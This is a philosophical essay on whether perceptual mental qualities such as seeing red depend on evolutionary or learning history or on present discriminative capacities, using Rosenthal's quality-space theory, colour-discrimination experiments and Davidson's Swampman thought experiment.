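# Do mental qualities depend on a history of perceiving or on present capacities?

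## Mental qualities, discrimination and the swampman case

A mental quality is the property of a perceptual state that differs between seeing red and seeing green. Sounds, smells and tastes have their own mental qualities. Many philosophers and psychologists identify these qualities by their role in perception. On this view, the red of a visual experience is whatever about the experience lets a person pick out red things and tell them from orange ones. This doesn't settle whether a state has the quality red only if states of its kind played that role in the past, while a species evolved or an individual learned, or whether it is enough that the state could play that role now.

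Ordinary people have both a history of perceiving and a present ability to discriminate, so they can't help us decide whether mental qualities depend on the history or the ability. Suppose instead that some loose matter falls by chance into the exact physical arrangement of a living adult. The duplicate has no parents and has never seen anything. It opens its eyes in front of a ripe tomato and a lime. Its visual cortex responds just as the original person's would, and it reaches for the tomato. Someone who looks only at its ability to sort objects will be inclined to say that it is in a state with the quality red. Someone who ties qualities to what a visual system evolved or learned to detect will say that it is not, or not yet. The rival accounts also differ over which past matters and which abilities count.

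Whether the duplicate is conscious is a separate question from whether it has mental qualities. This separation may sound odd and needs some defence, since most people encounter the quality red only in conscious experience.

### Qualities without awareness

In *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, the philosopher David Rosenthal (2025) starts from a mental quality's perceptual role, meaning its role in detecting stimuli and telling them apart. If a person notices a flash, we learn that the flash produced some quality, but hardly which. We learn more from discrimination, because a person who can tell two stimuli apart must respond to them with two different qualities. People already rely on this role in everyday speech when they describe an experience by the objects that usually cause it, for example by saying that a patch looks like the yellow of a lemon and not that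 of a canary.

Many philosophers think that this leaves out consciousness, which they consider essential to every mental quality. They hold that we learn what a quality is only by having it. Ned Block, for example, holds that words can only point readers towards an experience they must have first-hand. Rosenthal (2023) replies in *Qualities and Consciousness* that experiments show perceivers discriminate colours they are not aware of seeing.

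*Colour constancy for an unseen surface* (Norman, Akins and colleagues, 2014) reports the most elaborate of these experiments. The researchers flashed a coloured patch, the prime, for 12.5 or 37.5 milliseconds. A second coloured shape, the mask, followed 50 milliseconds after the prime's onset and kept most participants from seeing the prime. Participants had to identify the mask's colour as fast as they could. The prime appeared under simulated direct sunlight and the mask under simulated average daylight, so the mask could match the prime in one of two ways. A blue mask had the same surface colour as the prime, as a sheet of paper keeps its colour when someone carries it from one lamp to another. A green mask sent the eye the same mixture of light as the prime but represented a different surface. Participants identified the mask with the matching surface faster, by about 26 milliseconds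 with the shorter prime and 31 with the longer one.

A separate phase tested whether the ten participants could see the prime. They rated their confidence that it was there, and on average their ratings did not reliably distinguish its presence from its absence. However, two of them could detect the longer primes, and a null result with ten people is weak evidence that nobody saw the prime. In the third experiment, which is cleaner, Norman and colleagues added dark rings around the edges of the mask to rule out an effect of shared contrast with the background. No participant could detect the prime at either duration, and the matching surface still had an advantage of about 14 and 29 milliseconds.

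Forced-choice experiments provide a second kind of evidence. Participants must guess about something they say they did not perceive, and they guess better than chance. Rosenthal cites work from 1983 in which people guessed the colours of masked stimuli with over 80 per cent accuracy while reporting that they saw none. Psychologists disagree about how to interpret such results. *New methods, old questions*, a review of research on unconscious perception, explains that researchers who use a subjective threshold accept participants' reports, so they count good guessing without reported awareness as unconscious perception. Researchers who use an objective threshold count any above-chance discrimination as a sign of awareness. This is a strong objection to treating the 80 per cent result as unconscious perception, but a much weaker one for the priming result, because those participants mostly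 failed the detection test too.

One can also grant that the brain registers the unseen colour but deny that this involves a mental quality. Rosenthal answers that if neural processing alone sufficed for unconscious discrimination, it would suffice for conscious discrimination too, and conscious qualities would then play no role. That does not quite follow, since the brain might discriminate colours in one way consciously and in another unconsciously. But an experiment by Diana Raffman gives Rosenthal a case that is harder for his opponents to answer. Her participants looked at pairs of colour patches in plain view and judged some slightly different patches to be the same. When they then adjusted a disc to match each pair, their settings gradually shifted with the differences in wavelength they had failed to notice. So even when they saw the colours consciously, they discriminated between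 them more finely than they were aware of.

So Rosenthal uses one theory for mental qualities and another for consciousness. He thinks a state's perceptual role determines which quality it has, while a separate awareness of being in the state makes it conscious. A person could then have a state with the quality red, be aware of it as green, and report seeing green, yet react as if primed for red. Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014) say explicitly in *Quality-space theory in olfaction* that their theory of qualities does not explain consciousness, which needs a further theory. A reader who remains convinced that all qualities are conscious can still ask which quality, if any, the duplicate's state has in the tomato case.

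### How to build a quality space

Rosenthal identifies a state's quality by its position in a quality space. This is a map, built from what a creature can discriminate, in which each quality's relations to the others determine its position. The construction begins with stimuli because an experimenter can control and repeat a stimulus but not an experience.

Suppose an experimenter shows someone an orange-red sample and makes tiny physical changes to it until the person can only just tell the new sample from the old. The two samples then differ by a just noticeable difference, or JND, the smallest difference that this person can reliably detect. Reliability is statistical here because a person's answers about the same pair can vary. The experimenter therefore presents the pair many times and counts it as discriminated if the person is right often enough, with the threshold set partly by convention.

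Repeating the process from each new sample, in every direction in which the sample can vary, extends the map one just-noticeable difference at a time. The map ends where a further change yields nothing the person can perceive.

The number of dimensions in the map depends on the just noticeable differences (JNDs) between samples and isn't chosen beforehand. Three samples fit on a line if each is one JND from the next and the first is two from the last. If all three are one JND from each other, they must form a triangle, which takes two dimensions, and a fourth sample one JND from all three requires a third dimension. For colour, Young and colleagues report that the resulting dimensions correspond to hue, saturation and brightness. The number of JNDs between two samples also measures their similarity, so red is more similar to orange than to green because fewer JNDs separate them. No chain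 of JNDs connects red to the sound of a trumpet, and Rosenthal uses this to tell the senses apart without asking what seeing or hearing feels like.

The last step is to move from the map of stimuli to the mind. If a person can tell two samples apart, seeing one must differ from seeing the other in some way within the person. If we call what differs a mental quality, there must be one for each place on the map, and the qualities must be related to each other as the samples are. Young and colleagues describe this step as an inference to the best explanation, since differences in quality best explain how the person discriminates between the samples. Nobody compares a map of qualities directly with the map of stimuli. The quality red is then the property of a perceptual state that enables a person to tell a certain sample from its immediate neighbours on the map.

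Some consequences are less obvious:

- The map follows the perceiver and not the physics. Two lights with quite different mixtures of wavelengths can be indistinguishable to the human eye, and they then share a place on the map and produce the same quality.
- The places are small regions, not points, and they can overlap. A sample may be indistinguishable from each of two others that the person can tell apart.
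- Relations alone can pick out a quality only if the space is lopsided. In a perfectly symmetrical space, two places could have exactly the same relations to everything else. Young and colleagues hold that the space of every known sense is asymmetric, though they admit that detailed work exists for only some of them.
- The map lists the qualities a person is able to have. It does not predict which one will occur on a given occasion. A grey picture of a banana can look faintly yellow, because the viewer knows what bananas look like.

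Rosenthal does not expect anyone to carry out the whole procedure, which would take far too long. He offers it as a theoretical account of what the qualities are. Measuring even part of colour space has been slow. The classic data, which David MacAdam published in 1942, consist of 25 small ellipses of barely distinguishable colours, all from a single observer at one level of brightness. *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* (2026) still uses them as test data. In *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026) covered only one flat slice of colour space, again at constant brightness. The slice has two dimensions, but each test needs two colours, so the experimenters had to explore a four-dimensional space.

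Hong and colleagues showed eight participants three rounded objects on a screen, two of them with the same surface colour, and asked them to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed a third of the time, and the threshold was the colour difference at which participants succeeded two thirds of the time. Each participant did about 6,000 trials, which a computer chose to be as informative as possible. A statistical model then estimated thresholds for the untested colours, assuming that the noise in colour vision changes smoothly from one colour to the next. The researchers checked the model's predictions against another 6,000 trials per person, which the model had not used. Thresholds were smallest near the grey of the background and grew with distance from it. All the participants showed this pattern, but their thresholds differed in detail, most of all far from grey. If mental qualities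 depend on which colours a person can tell apart, then no two of these people have quite the same set, and Rosenthal accepts this.

The experimenter never had to know how a participant acquired the ability to tell the samples apart. One could run the same trials on the chance duplicate from the opening example and obtain the same map as for the original person. The rival accounts disagree about whether that gives the duplicate the same qualities.

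### Davidson's swampman

The duplicate is known in philosophy as Swampman, from a 1987 thought experiment by Donald Davidson. Davidson imagines standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica, made of different molecules. Swampman leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and seems to return their greetings in English. It moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

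Davidson still thought that he and Swampman would differ. Swampman cannot recognise his friends, since it never met them, and it cannot remember his house. When it makes the sound "house", it does not mean what he means by the word, because it did not learn the sound in circumstances that would give the sound that meaning, or any meaning. He could not see how Swampman had thoughts. He did not restrict thinking to creatures born in the usual way, but added in a note that Swampman needs time to build up a history of dealings with the things it is supposed to be talking and thinking about.

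Davidson's swampman story is about meaning and thought, and colour sensations play no part in it. He told it in an essay on self-knowledge, where he addressed how people can know their own thoughts if facts outside them help determine what those thoughts are.

Other philosophers soon used the case against theories that Davidson had not been discussing. In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) describes a dispute between people who find it obvious that Swampman's states are about things and philosophers whose theories appear to rule this out, including Ruth Millikan, David Papineau, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander. On those theories, a state is about something because of what the mechanism behind it is for, and what a mechanism is for depends on its history. Lalor gives the example of a man who clutches his chest during a heart attack just as an exact duplicate of him materialises,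 also clutching its chest. Something is wrong with the man, because his heart is supposed to pump blood, but on the historical view nothing is wrong with the duplicate, whose "heart" was never selected to do anything. Likewise, the duplicate's visual cortex does not have the function of registering the edges of objects, so it cannot register them rightly or wrongly.

That applies the Swampman case to perception, but only to the question of what Swampman's perceptual states are about. Others extended the case to sensory qualities. This extension is tempting for anyone who thinks, as Rosenthal does, that a mental quality also represents the stimulus whose place on the map corresponds to its own. If history determines what a state represents, it might also determine the state's quality. But one can consistently hold that Swampman has no thoughts about tomatoes, because it has no past contact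 with them, and that its visual state has the same red quality as anyone else's.

### Embeddings and frozen networks

A similar puzzle arises for real machines. An artificial neural network receives a picture as a long series of numbers, several for each pixel, and puts them through many rounds of arithmetic determined by other numbers, called weights. Along the way, it produces a new list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, called the picture's embedding. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and similar inputs usually end up with nearby embeddings. For example, the embeddings of two tomato photographs may be closer to each other than to the embedding of a lime photograph.

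This looks much like a quality space, except that the distances between embeddings come directly from the network's internal numbers, while the distances in a quality space come from what a creature can tell apart. Two embeddings may differ slightly without the difference affecting what the network does next.

A frozen network is one whose weights no longer change. It still turns new pictures into embeddings, but it no longer learns from them. Its training is over, though it can still sort pictures. If the network also handles language, its users may then give it only text. It has sorted images in the past but now receives none. Someone could always give it a picture again, so it is unclear whether it has lost the ability in any sense that matters.

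Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a network that had been trained for months on photographs. Given a picture of a tomato, the two networks would compute the same embedding, although only one of them had a tomato among its training images.

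## What counts as history and what counts as present capacity

A system's history can include evolution as well as training. Human eyes and the brain areas that use them have their present form because ancestors who saw slightly better left more descendants. A part's selected function is the effect that led natural selection to favour its predecessors. On the evolutionary account, a state has its quality because of what natural selection shaped its sensory system to detect. Fred Dretske's theory of experience is of this kind. As McIntyre explains in *Naturalizing Phenomenology*, Dretske holds that a system represents a property if and only if it has the function of indicating that property, as a speedometer has for speed.

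On the learning account, a state has its quality because of what it came to detect through the individual's own learning. Evolution and learning usually work together, but an ability to tell things apart can come from one without the other. A perfumer may learn to distinguish two synthetic musks although no ancestor smelled either. An animal may sort some colours the first time it opens its eyes, before learning anything about them.

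A state may also have responded to things in the past without selection or learning. Lalor argues that a single act of perception can be enough for Swampman's states to be about something. In his example, Swampman, a duplicate of Lalor, appears just as Lalor is about to shoo away a fly. Both begin to move their hands, and Swampman happens to have a fly in front of it too. Swampman follows the fly with its eyes and keeps waving. Within moments, Lalor thinks, the states that control its hand are about the fly. If something moved Swampman from planet to planet too fast to complete even one look, its states would be about nothing. If the same holds for qualities, Swampman would lack the quality red for its first second or so. But one look at a tomato is weak evidence of what a state is for, since the tomato is round, shiny and close by as well as red.

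Descent by copying is another candidate for history. If swampmen had children, the children's eyes would exist because their parents' eyes worked well enough to keep the parents alive. Lalor counts this as natural selection, though an odd case because it favours a whole organism at once instead of one trait at a time. Copying can also happen without selection. If a machine scanned Davidson and printed a duplicate, the duplicate would not be a swampman, because the arrangement of its visual cortex would be copied from one that evolution had shaped. Defenders of the evolutionary account have to decide whether such a copy inherits the original's selected function.

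### Abilities, possible abilities and inner structure

The word "present" is just as ambiguous. Rosenthal tests an individual at a particular time, and he expects a person's set of qualities to vary somewhat over time. Yet his map covers every quality the individual is "capable of having". Berger, in *Quality-Space Functionalism about Color*, describes the map of colours as a map of dispositions. Psychologists build it from the comparisons people actually make, but it represents how those people would sort any coloured sample, including ones they never see.

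What someone would do depends on what we imagine changing. On the narrow present-capacity account, a state has its quality because of the discriminations it enables with the sense organs now attached. On the wide version, discriminations that the state would enable if someone attached working organs count too. (Philosophers often use these words differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000), a narrow quality is one that exact physical duplicates must share, and a wide quality is one that they might not.)

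On the structure-only account, a state has its quality because of its similarity relations to other internal states, regardless of which stimuli they respond to. Rosenthal quotes a demand close to this from the philosopher Austen Clark, that a quality space should record similarities among the qualities and "mention no stimuli". An argument by Adam Pautz, summarised in the encyclopedia, gives one reason for leaving stimuli out. Blue looks more like purple than like green, but blue surfaces reflect light more like green surfaces than purple ones. Pautz argues that the similarities between colour experiences match brain activity better than they match anything in the objects. This is evidence against theories that derive the similarities from the physics of surfaces. It is a much weaker objection to Rosenthal, who measures similarity by counting just noticeable differences.

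In *Duplicating Thoughts*, Ludwig (1996) sorts theories of thought in a similar way. What he calls historical externalism is the view that what a person thinks depends partly on past dealings with the world. Synchronic externalists hold that it depends on the person's dispositions and present surroundings, and internalists hold that it depends on nothing outside the person. Ludwig points out that internalism does not by itself imply that a physical duplicate has thoughts, because an internalist need not believe that physical make-up determines them. Similarly, to conclude that Swampman's state is red, defenders of the structure-only account must add that physical duplicates have the same similarity relations among their states.

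### History as a cause and history as a part

Almost everyone agrees that colour vision has a history. They disagree about whether that history only produced the thing that has the quality or is part of what it is to have the quality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* (2002) illustrates the difference with mosquito bites and cancer. A mark on the skin is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it, so a physically identical mark made by a surgeon wouldn't be one. Radiation can cause cancer, but whether someone has cancer depends on the present state of the body, so a tumour with the same cells and a different cause would be cancer too.

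On the evolutionary and learning accounts, the quality red is like a mosquito bite, which must have a particular cause. On the other accounts it is like cancer, which can have different causes, so anything that produced the right abilities or the right structure would do. Rosenthal can therefore treat learning as important without adopting the learning account. He says that infants must learn to calibrate the spatial information from one sense against that from another, so that a thing looks about as large as it feels. But he identifies the resulting qualities by what the individual can tell apart. Learning the calibration is only how people acquire that ability, and Swampman would have the same calibration by luck.

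Ludwig similarly argues that if learning a word is just a causal process that leaves a person disposed to use it in certain ways, then Swampman, which has those dispositions, is no worse off than we are.

This limits what experiments can show. If animals raised in darkness never managed to sort colours, that would be good evidence that animals need visual experience to develop the ability. Someone who thinks that only present abilities matter could accept this and still hold that an animal that gained the same ability in another way would have the same mental qualities.

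### Some quality or this quality

Ludwig distinguishes whether his duplicate would have the same thoughts as he does from whether it would have any thoughts. A duplicate in very different surroundings might have thoughts that differ from his. He objects that people often confuse the two questions. Even a sound argument that some of our thoughts depend on our relations to the environment wouldn't show that a creature without those relations had no thoughts at all.

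The same separation applies to qualities, because one factor may give a state a visual quality and another may make that quality red instead of green. A person can represent the colour red by saying "red" aloud or sending it in Morse code, but nobody thinks that the Morse signal has the quality red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on representational theories therefore adds the condition that the representation must come from a normal human visual system or something that functions like one. Swampman's visual system meets this condition because it functions like a human one. A philosopher could then let history decide which colour Swampman's states represent. On such a theory, Swampman's lack of history would be a problem only for explaining which colour quality those states have.

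One could also combine history and present ability the other way round. Perhaps a state has a mental quality only if it belongs to a system that evolved for perceiving, but its present place among the discriminations determines which quality. Swampman's states would then have no mental qualities, but an ordinary person whose discriminations changed would get new ones without further evolution. So showing that the history of a visual system matters somewhere would still leave most of the dispute open.

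### Masked and lost capacities

A blindfold keeps light from a person's eyes but doesn't remove her ability to tell red from green, just as packing foam keeps a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. Philosophers call such a capacity masked, a term unrelated to the coloured masks in the priming experiments. If someone has lost both eyes, removing an obstacle would not let her see. If we count only the organs she has, she has lost the capacity. A network that still has its image input but receives only words is like the blindfolded person, and one whose image input an engineer has deleted is like the person without eyes.

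A present-capacity account has to count masked capacities as present. Otherwise people would lose their colour qualities whenever someone turned off the light. Berger avoids this by asking what creatures would discriminate under standard viewing conditions. The philosopher Michael Tye makes a similar appeal to optimal conditions in a rival theory. He holds that a state represents a property if, in those conditions, the state would occur if and only if the property was there, and because it was there.

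An account based on present capacity must also say which conditions are standard. For human beings, daylight on Earth is the obvious choice because human eyes evolved in it. That reason does not apply to Swampman, which has no evolutionary history. Lalor imagines Swampman arriving on a planet where light travels so chaotically that its eyes give it no useful information. Saying that the planet masks Swampman's capacity, as a blindfold would, requires some reason to treat earthly light as the standard. A defender of present capacity could answer, without appealing to history, that the standard conditions for a system are those in which it discriminates most finely. A creature could then have mental qualities because of what it would do in lighting that it will never encounter.

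The line between a masked ability and a lost one isn't sharp either. A cataract clouds the lens, which is part of the eye, and a surgeon can replace the lens while leaving the retina, the nerve and the brain as they were. Most of us would say that the surgery unblocked the patient's colour vision rather than created it. If so, it is hard to say why replacing a retina must do something different.

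### Verdicts on five cases

To compare the accounts, suppose that each person's visual cortex is in the same state, the one a ripe tomato normally produces in an ordinary adult. The ordinary adult and Swampman with eyes are looking at a tomato. In the other three cases the brain produces the state itself, as it might in a vivid dream. The adult who lost both eyes did so recently, in an accident that left her brain unharmed. Swampman without eyes is a chance duplicate of her.

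| Case | Evolutionary | Learning | Narrow present-capacity | Wide present-capacity | Structure-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Red | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Blindfolded adult | Red | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Adult who has lost both eyes | Red | Red | None | Red | Red |
| Swampman with eyes | None | None at first | Red | Red | Red |
| Swampman without eyes | None | None | None | Red, if suitable eyes count | Red |

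These verdicts are based on the assumption that one factor determines both whether a state has a quality and which quality it has. The accounts agree about the ordinary adult, and also about the blindfolded adult, because she still has her eyes.

The accounts differ on the adult who has lost her eyes. On the evolutionary account her state is still red, because a part can keep its function when it can no longer perform it, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. On the learning account it is red because of what she learned to detect while she could see. The verdict is the same on the structure-only account, because the relations among her internal states haven't changed. On the wide present-capacity account the state is red because it would again help her pick out tomatoes if working eyes were joined to her optic nerves. The narrow account is the only one on which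 the state has no quality, because the organs she now has don't enable her to tell any colours apart.

The accounts divide differently over Swampman, whose eyes work. It can sort tomatoes from limes, and its inner states stand in the same relations as anyone's, so its state is red on both present-capacity accounts and on the structure-only account. On the evolutionary account the state has no quality, because natural selection did not shape this visual system to detect anything. On the learning account the state has no quality when Swampman first opens its eyes, but might acquire one after some practice with fruit. Lalor reports that Karen Neander rejects even this later acquisition for the contents of beliefs. She thinks that learning needs perceptual abilities that already have evolved functions, so Swampman can at best "replica-learn". A learning account of qualities that included her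 requirement would imply that Swampman could never acquire any.

A Swampman without eyes has no relevant past, can't sort colours now, and can't begin to learn about them. Its mental state can have a red quality only because of its inner structure or because of what it could do if it had eyes.

### Two uncomfortable results

Critics of the historical accounts find it hard to believe that Davidson's state has the quality red while Swampman's has none, although their brains are doing exactly the same thing and differ only in their past. The narrow present-capacity account has a similar result within one person's life. Suppose a woman dreams of a tomato on Monday, loses her eyes on Tuesday and has the same dream on Wednesday, with the same activity in her visual cortex. On the narrow account, her state has the quality red on Monday and no quality on Wednesday, although her brain differs only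 in what is attached to it. Anyone who thinks a difference in the past is too remote from the brain state to matter should ask why the loss of her eyes isn't also too remote.

The woman may be harder to explain away than Swampman. She can tell us that the tomato in Wednesday's dream looked red. Swampman can make the same sounds, but a follower of Davidson will reply that they don't mean anything yet. That reply doesn't work against her report, because she learned the word "red" in the usual way. Our judgements about Swampman are also less firm than people often suppose. Ludwig thinks that untutored intuition is little guide to whether Swampman actually has thoughts, and he claims only that it could have them. He asks us to suppose that he had come into existence by chance after the first sentence of his paper. He would then be wrong to think that he had a wife, parents and colleagues, but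 he finds nothing inconceivable in the supposition.

A defender of the narrow account can answer with Rosenthal's separation of qualities from awareness. Rosenthal holds that it can subjectively appear to someone that she is seeing red when she isn't seeing anything. So on Wednesday it might seem to the woman that she is in a state with the quality red when no state of hers has that quality, and her report would honestly describe how things seemed. This answer is consistent, but it requires a hidden difference between two dreams that seem the same to her and involve the same activity in her visual cortex, and the only support for that difference is the narrow account itself.

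### How much may be attached

On the wide account, both dreams are red, and so is the state of Swampman with eyes, which strongly supports the account for anyone who shares those judgements. But the phrase "organs that could be attached" needs a limit. If those organs include the visual cortex as well as eyes, someone who had lost both would still count as having colour qualities. Without any limit, even a stone would have the capacity to tell red from green, because a surgeon could join a whole animal to it and the combination would sort colours.

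In the stone's case, we want to say that the new capacity belongs to the animal or to the combination, not to the stone. Philosophers have discussed a related problem about tools. Menary (2010), in *The Extended Mind*, quotes Andy Clark and David Chalmers's view that a person and an external object in two-way interaction can form a coupled system, which is "a cognitive system in its own right". Their opponents can accept that the object helps the person think but deny that it is part of the thinking. Rowlands (2013), in *Mark Rowlands on the Extended Mind*, likewise distinguishes what a mental process is made of from what it depends on. If we attach eyes to the woman, we could say that her own capacity has returned because she has the input it depends on, or that a larger system now exists with a capacity she lacked. Defenders of the wide account need the first description for eyes and the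 second for the stone.

Defenders of a wide account might allow only additions that restore what a system used to have. This limit handles the woman and the stone, but it makes the account partly historical. A Swampman without eyes never had any, so its state would have no quality while the woman's was red, even though the two are physically identical.

A more promising limit allows the added part to deliver signals but not to sort them. The woman's brain still has different states ready for different colours, and eyes would only connect those states to the world. The stone has no such states. We should also exclude additions that work only after months of further learning, since a person who could learn French in a year doesn't speak it now. With both limits, the capacity depends mainly on what is already in the system.

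Eyes don't fit this limit perfectly, because they do some of the sorting themselves. The human retina has three kinds of colour-sensitive cell, called cones, and other cells in the eye compare their responses before any signal reaches the brain. If we attached eyes in which the pigments of two kinds of cone were swapped, they might fit the same nerves equally well, but some of the brain states that used to follow red light would now follow green. A state that would help its owner pick out tomatoes with ordinary eyes might help her pick out limes with the altered pair. On the wide account, we can say that the state has some colour quality, but we can't say which one until we specify which eyes to attach.

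For the woman, we can specify eyes like the ones she lost, but that again relies on her past. For her chance duplicate, a defender could point to its genes, which match hers and would normally lead an embryo to develop ordinary human eyes. Those genes are part of the duplicate's present make-up, so this answer avoids history. Still, an adult can't regrow its eyes, and it isn't obvious why genetic instructions that an adult body no longer follows should determine the quality of a state in its brain. The defender could instead say that the state is red whichever eyes we attach, because of its place among the other states. But then the imagined eyes don't help determine the state's quality, and the wide account becomes the structure-only account.

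## Quality-space theory and the discriminations a creature can make now

Rosenthal makes a state's quality depend on what its owner can discriminate, so his theory seems to be about present capacities. But someone could accept how he orders colours and still hold that only a creature with the right past has mental qualities. Whether his theory allows this depends on what he and two philosophers with similar theories, Jacob Berger and Austen Clark, say about time.

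### Qualities at a time

Rosenthal thinks that any objective way of identifying a person's mental qualities must let them vary with her physical and psychological condition, because her ability to discriminate varies with it. In *Quality-Space Functionalism about Color*, Berger likewise gives a person a separate colour space for each time, and says that perceptual learning and intoxication, for example, can alter it.

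Suppose a man can normally tell two shades of green apart but can't after several glasses of wine. The wine alters how his brain responds to light, rather than merely masking the ability as a blindfold would. For Berger, the man's colour space has changed, and the two shades now share a place in it. His ancestry and childhood are the same as before, so someone who explains qualities by history would say that his visual states still have the function of telling those shades apart but are performing it badly. Rosenthal and Berger hold that the qualities come and go with the ability, which is strong evidence that they mean present ability.

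Berger and Rosenthal (2025), in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, are less clear about which organs count. They say that the sense organs and the cortex limit what a creature can discriminate. A person without eyes would fail every test with colour samples, so taken literally, the theory is the narrow present-capacity account. It then has the same awkward result for the woman who dreams of a tomato after losing her eyes. Berger and Rosenthal could adopt the wide version without changing much else.

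In *A Defense of Holistic Representationalism*, Berger says more about where the states come from. He thinks they are partly innate and that learning may adjust them, which is a claim about their causes. To make history part of what a quality is, he would also have to say that two creatures with the same dispositions but different origins could differ in their qualities. He doesn't say this, and in a footnote he comes close to denying it. He writes there that whether a creature perceives accurately by the standard of its own colour space is an "internalist matter". He contrasts this with judgements that depend on factors beyond the creature's internal constitution, and its past is one such factor.

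In *A Theory of Sentience*, Clark (2000) defines a quality space as an ordering of the qualities that a sense presents, in which similar qualities lie close together. Following Wilfrid Sellars, he distinguishes the red of an apple from the property of a person's experience that makes the apple look red, which he writes as red*. Red*, green* and the rest resemble and differ from one another in the same pattern as the colours of objects, although an experience of a red apple isn't itself red.

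Together with Clark's demand that the space be described without reference to stimuli, this leans towards the structure-only account but doesn't fully commit him to it. By a sensory process he means everything from the sense organ's first response to a stimulus up to the later visual areas of the brain, so he keeps the inner states connected to the world. He also remarks that sensory capacities are older than our species and that human colour vision is akin to that of fish, but he doesn't use this ancestry to define the ordering.

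Rosenthal objects that ordering qualities by similarity has to rely on introspection, which is unreliable. He cites experiments in which people matched colours more slowly and less accurately when told to match how the colours looked to them than when told to match the objects' own colours. These results are a good reason to doubt that introspection can find the similarities among qualities, but they are much weaker evidence against the view that those similarities make the qualities what they are, whether or not anyone can find them.

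Clark has also suggested a method, taken from the philosopher W. V. Quine, that doesn't depend on introspection. Suppose an experimenter trains a pigeon to peck at a red light. If the pigeon then pecks at an orange light but not at a green one, red is more similar to orange than to green for that pigeon. Rosenthal replies that training a different response would probably produce a different ordering. Even so, the training reveals how the pigeon was already disposed to generalise, and isn't meant to give the pigeon its similarities.

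### An argument that Swampman has mental qualities

Rosenthal's 2025 paper does not mention Swampman, and neither do Berger's two papers or the one they wrote together. The following argument is therefore an inference from what they say about ordinary perceivers, and they might not accept it:

1. If a creature can perceptually discriminate two stimuli, they produce states in it with different mental qualities.
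2. What a creature can discriminate at a given time depends on how it would respond to stimuli at that time.
3. Two creatures with exactly the same physical make-up, in the same surroundings, would respond to the same stimuli in the same ways and with the same probabilities.
4. Swampman has exactly the physical make-up that Davidson had when the lightning struck.
5. So Swampman can discriminate whatever Davidson could.
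6. So Swampman has mental qualities, and because its map of discriminable stimuli is the same as Davidson's, they are the same qualities.

Rosenthal states the opening premise outright. Even people who deny that Swampman has thoughts usually accept that it would respond as Davidson did. Davidson's story depends on this, because nobody in it notices the replacement.

Swampman can have just noticeable differences before it has answered any trials, because the trials only measure an ability. One might object that a just noticeable difference is statistical, so Swampman can't have any until it has answered many times. Hong and colleagues gave each of their participants thousands of trials, and by the end of such an experiment Swampman would have a good deal of visual history. But if lightning produced 6,000 Swampmen and an experimenter gave each of them a single trial as soon as it opened its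 eyes, their combined answers would yield the same thresholds as Davidson's, although none of them had seen anything before. If someone doubts that they understand the instructions, the experimenter could use priming, which Rosenthal accepts as a sign of discrimination.

The word "perceptually" raises a more serious difficulty. A photographer's light meter responds to small changes in light, so it has something like just noticeable differences in brightness. Rosenthal compares people making perceptual decisions to measuring devices. In *Quality-Space Functionalism about Color*, Berger wants a purely behavioural notion of discrimination, which an experimenter can describe without mentioning minds. Swampman certainly discriminates colours by that standard, but the light meter also discriminates brightnesses, and few people think that it has mental qualities.

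If only perceivers count, we have to know whether Swampman is a perceiver before the argument can begin. Someone with a historical theory will deny that it is, because Swampman has, as Lalor puts it, "neither ancestry nor learning history".

Berger and Rosenthal don't require mental qualities to lead to thoughts, so their theory doesn't exclude the meter on the ground that its readings don't lead it to think anything. They do hold that the mental quality red disposes a person to judge that something red is there. But they also attribute mental qualities to fish and jumping spiders, in reply to an argument that such animals probably have no concepts. The requirement would also be risky for a defender of Swampman, since anyone who agrees with Davidson that Swampman has no thoughts could then exclude it along with the meter.

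A safer condition would require the same inner states to guide many kinds of behaviour, such as reaching, sorting and searching. Swampman meets that condition, but the meter doesn't. Rosenthal and Berger don't propose it, so this part of the argument is incomplete. An appeal to history wouldn't obviously complete it any better, because a light meter also has a history, having been designed by engineers to measure brightness. Defenders of the historical accounts also have to explain why a meter whose function is to detect light isn't a perceiver.

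In *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, Byrne rejects the argument for a different reason. He denies that there are any mental qualities as Rosenthal conceives of them. If he is right, neither Davidson nor Swampman has any, so Swampman's lack of a past makes no difference.

The argument doesn't rely on an intuition that Swampman must see red. This fits Rosenthal's view that intuitions about mental qualities are really theoretical claims, and that presenting them as intuitions protects them from criticism. He would presumably be equally suspicious of the intuition that Swampman sees red and the intuition that it can't.

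### Does "enables" mean "is for"?

Rosenthal says that a mental quality enables a person to discriminate a stimulus. A critic could suspect that this claim implies a purpose, and therefore a history of selection or design.

Berger compares colours to bottle openers, which can consist of almost anything as long as they play the right part in opening bottles. Suppose a meteorite lands with a notch that happens to fit a bottle cap. People may disagree about whether it is a bottle opener, since nobody made it for that purpose, but they will agree that it enables someone to open a bottle. A thing can enable an action by accident. In the same way, Swampman's visual states can enable it to pick out tomatoes, even if they have no purpose.

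Berger makes a similar point in a note to *Quality-Space Functionalism about Color*, saying that his functionalism isn't "teleological or adaptive". He is discussing the colours of objects, so the remark doesn't settle what he thinks about mental qualities. But he derives the space of visual states from the space of discriminable colours, and it would be strange if purposes played a role only in that derivation.

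In his paper on holistic representationalism, Berger discusses Adam Pautz's case of two men whose visual systems have the same evolved function but who discriminate colours differently. Maxwell is an ordinary man, and Twin Maxwell comes from a planet where brains evolved differently. Both look at a surface that we would call red. Their visual states are equally good at detecting how the surface reflects light, and evolution gave both visual systems the function of detecting this. But Maxwell groups the surface with orange ones, while Twin Maxwell groups it with green ones. Berger concludes that their experiences have different qualities, because the surface has a different place in each man's colour space.

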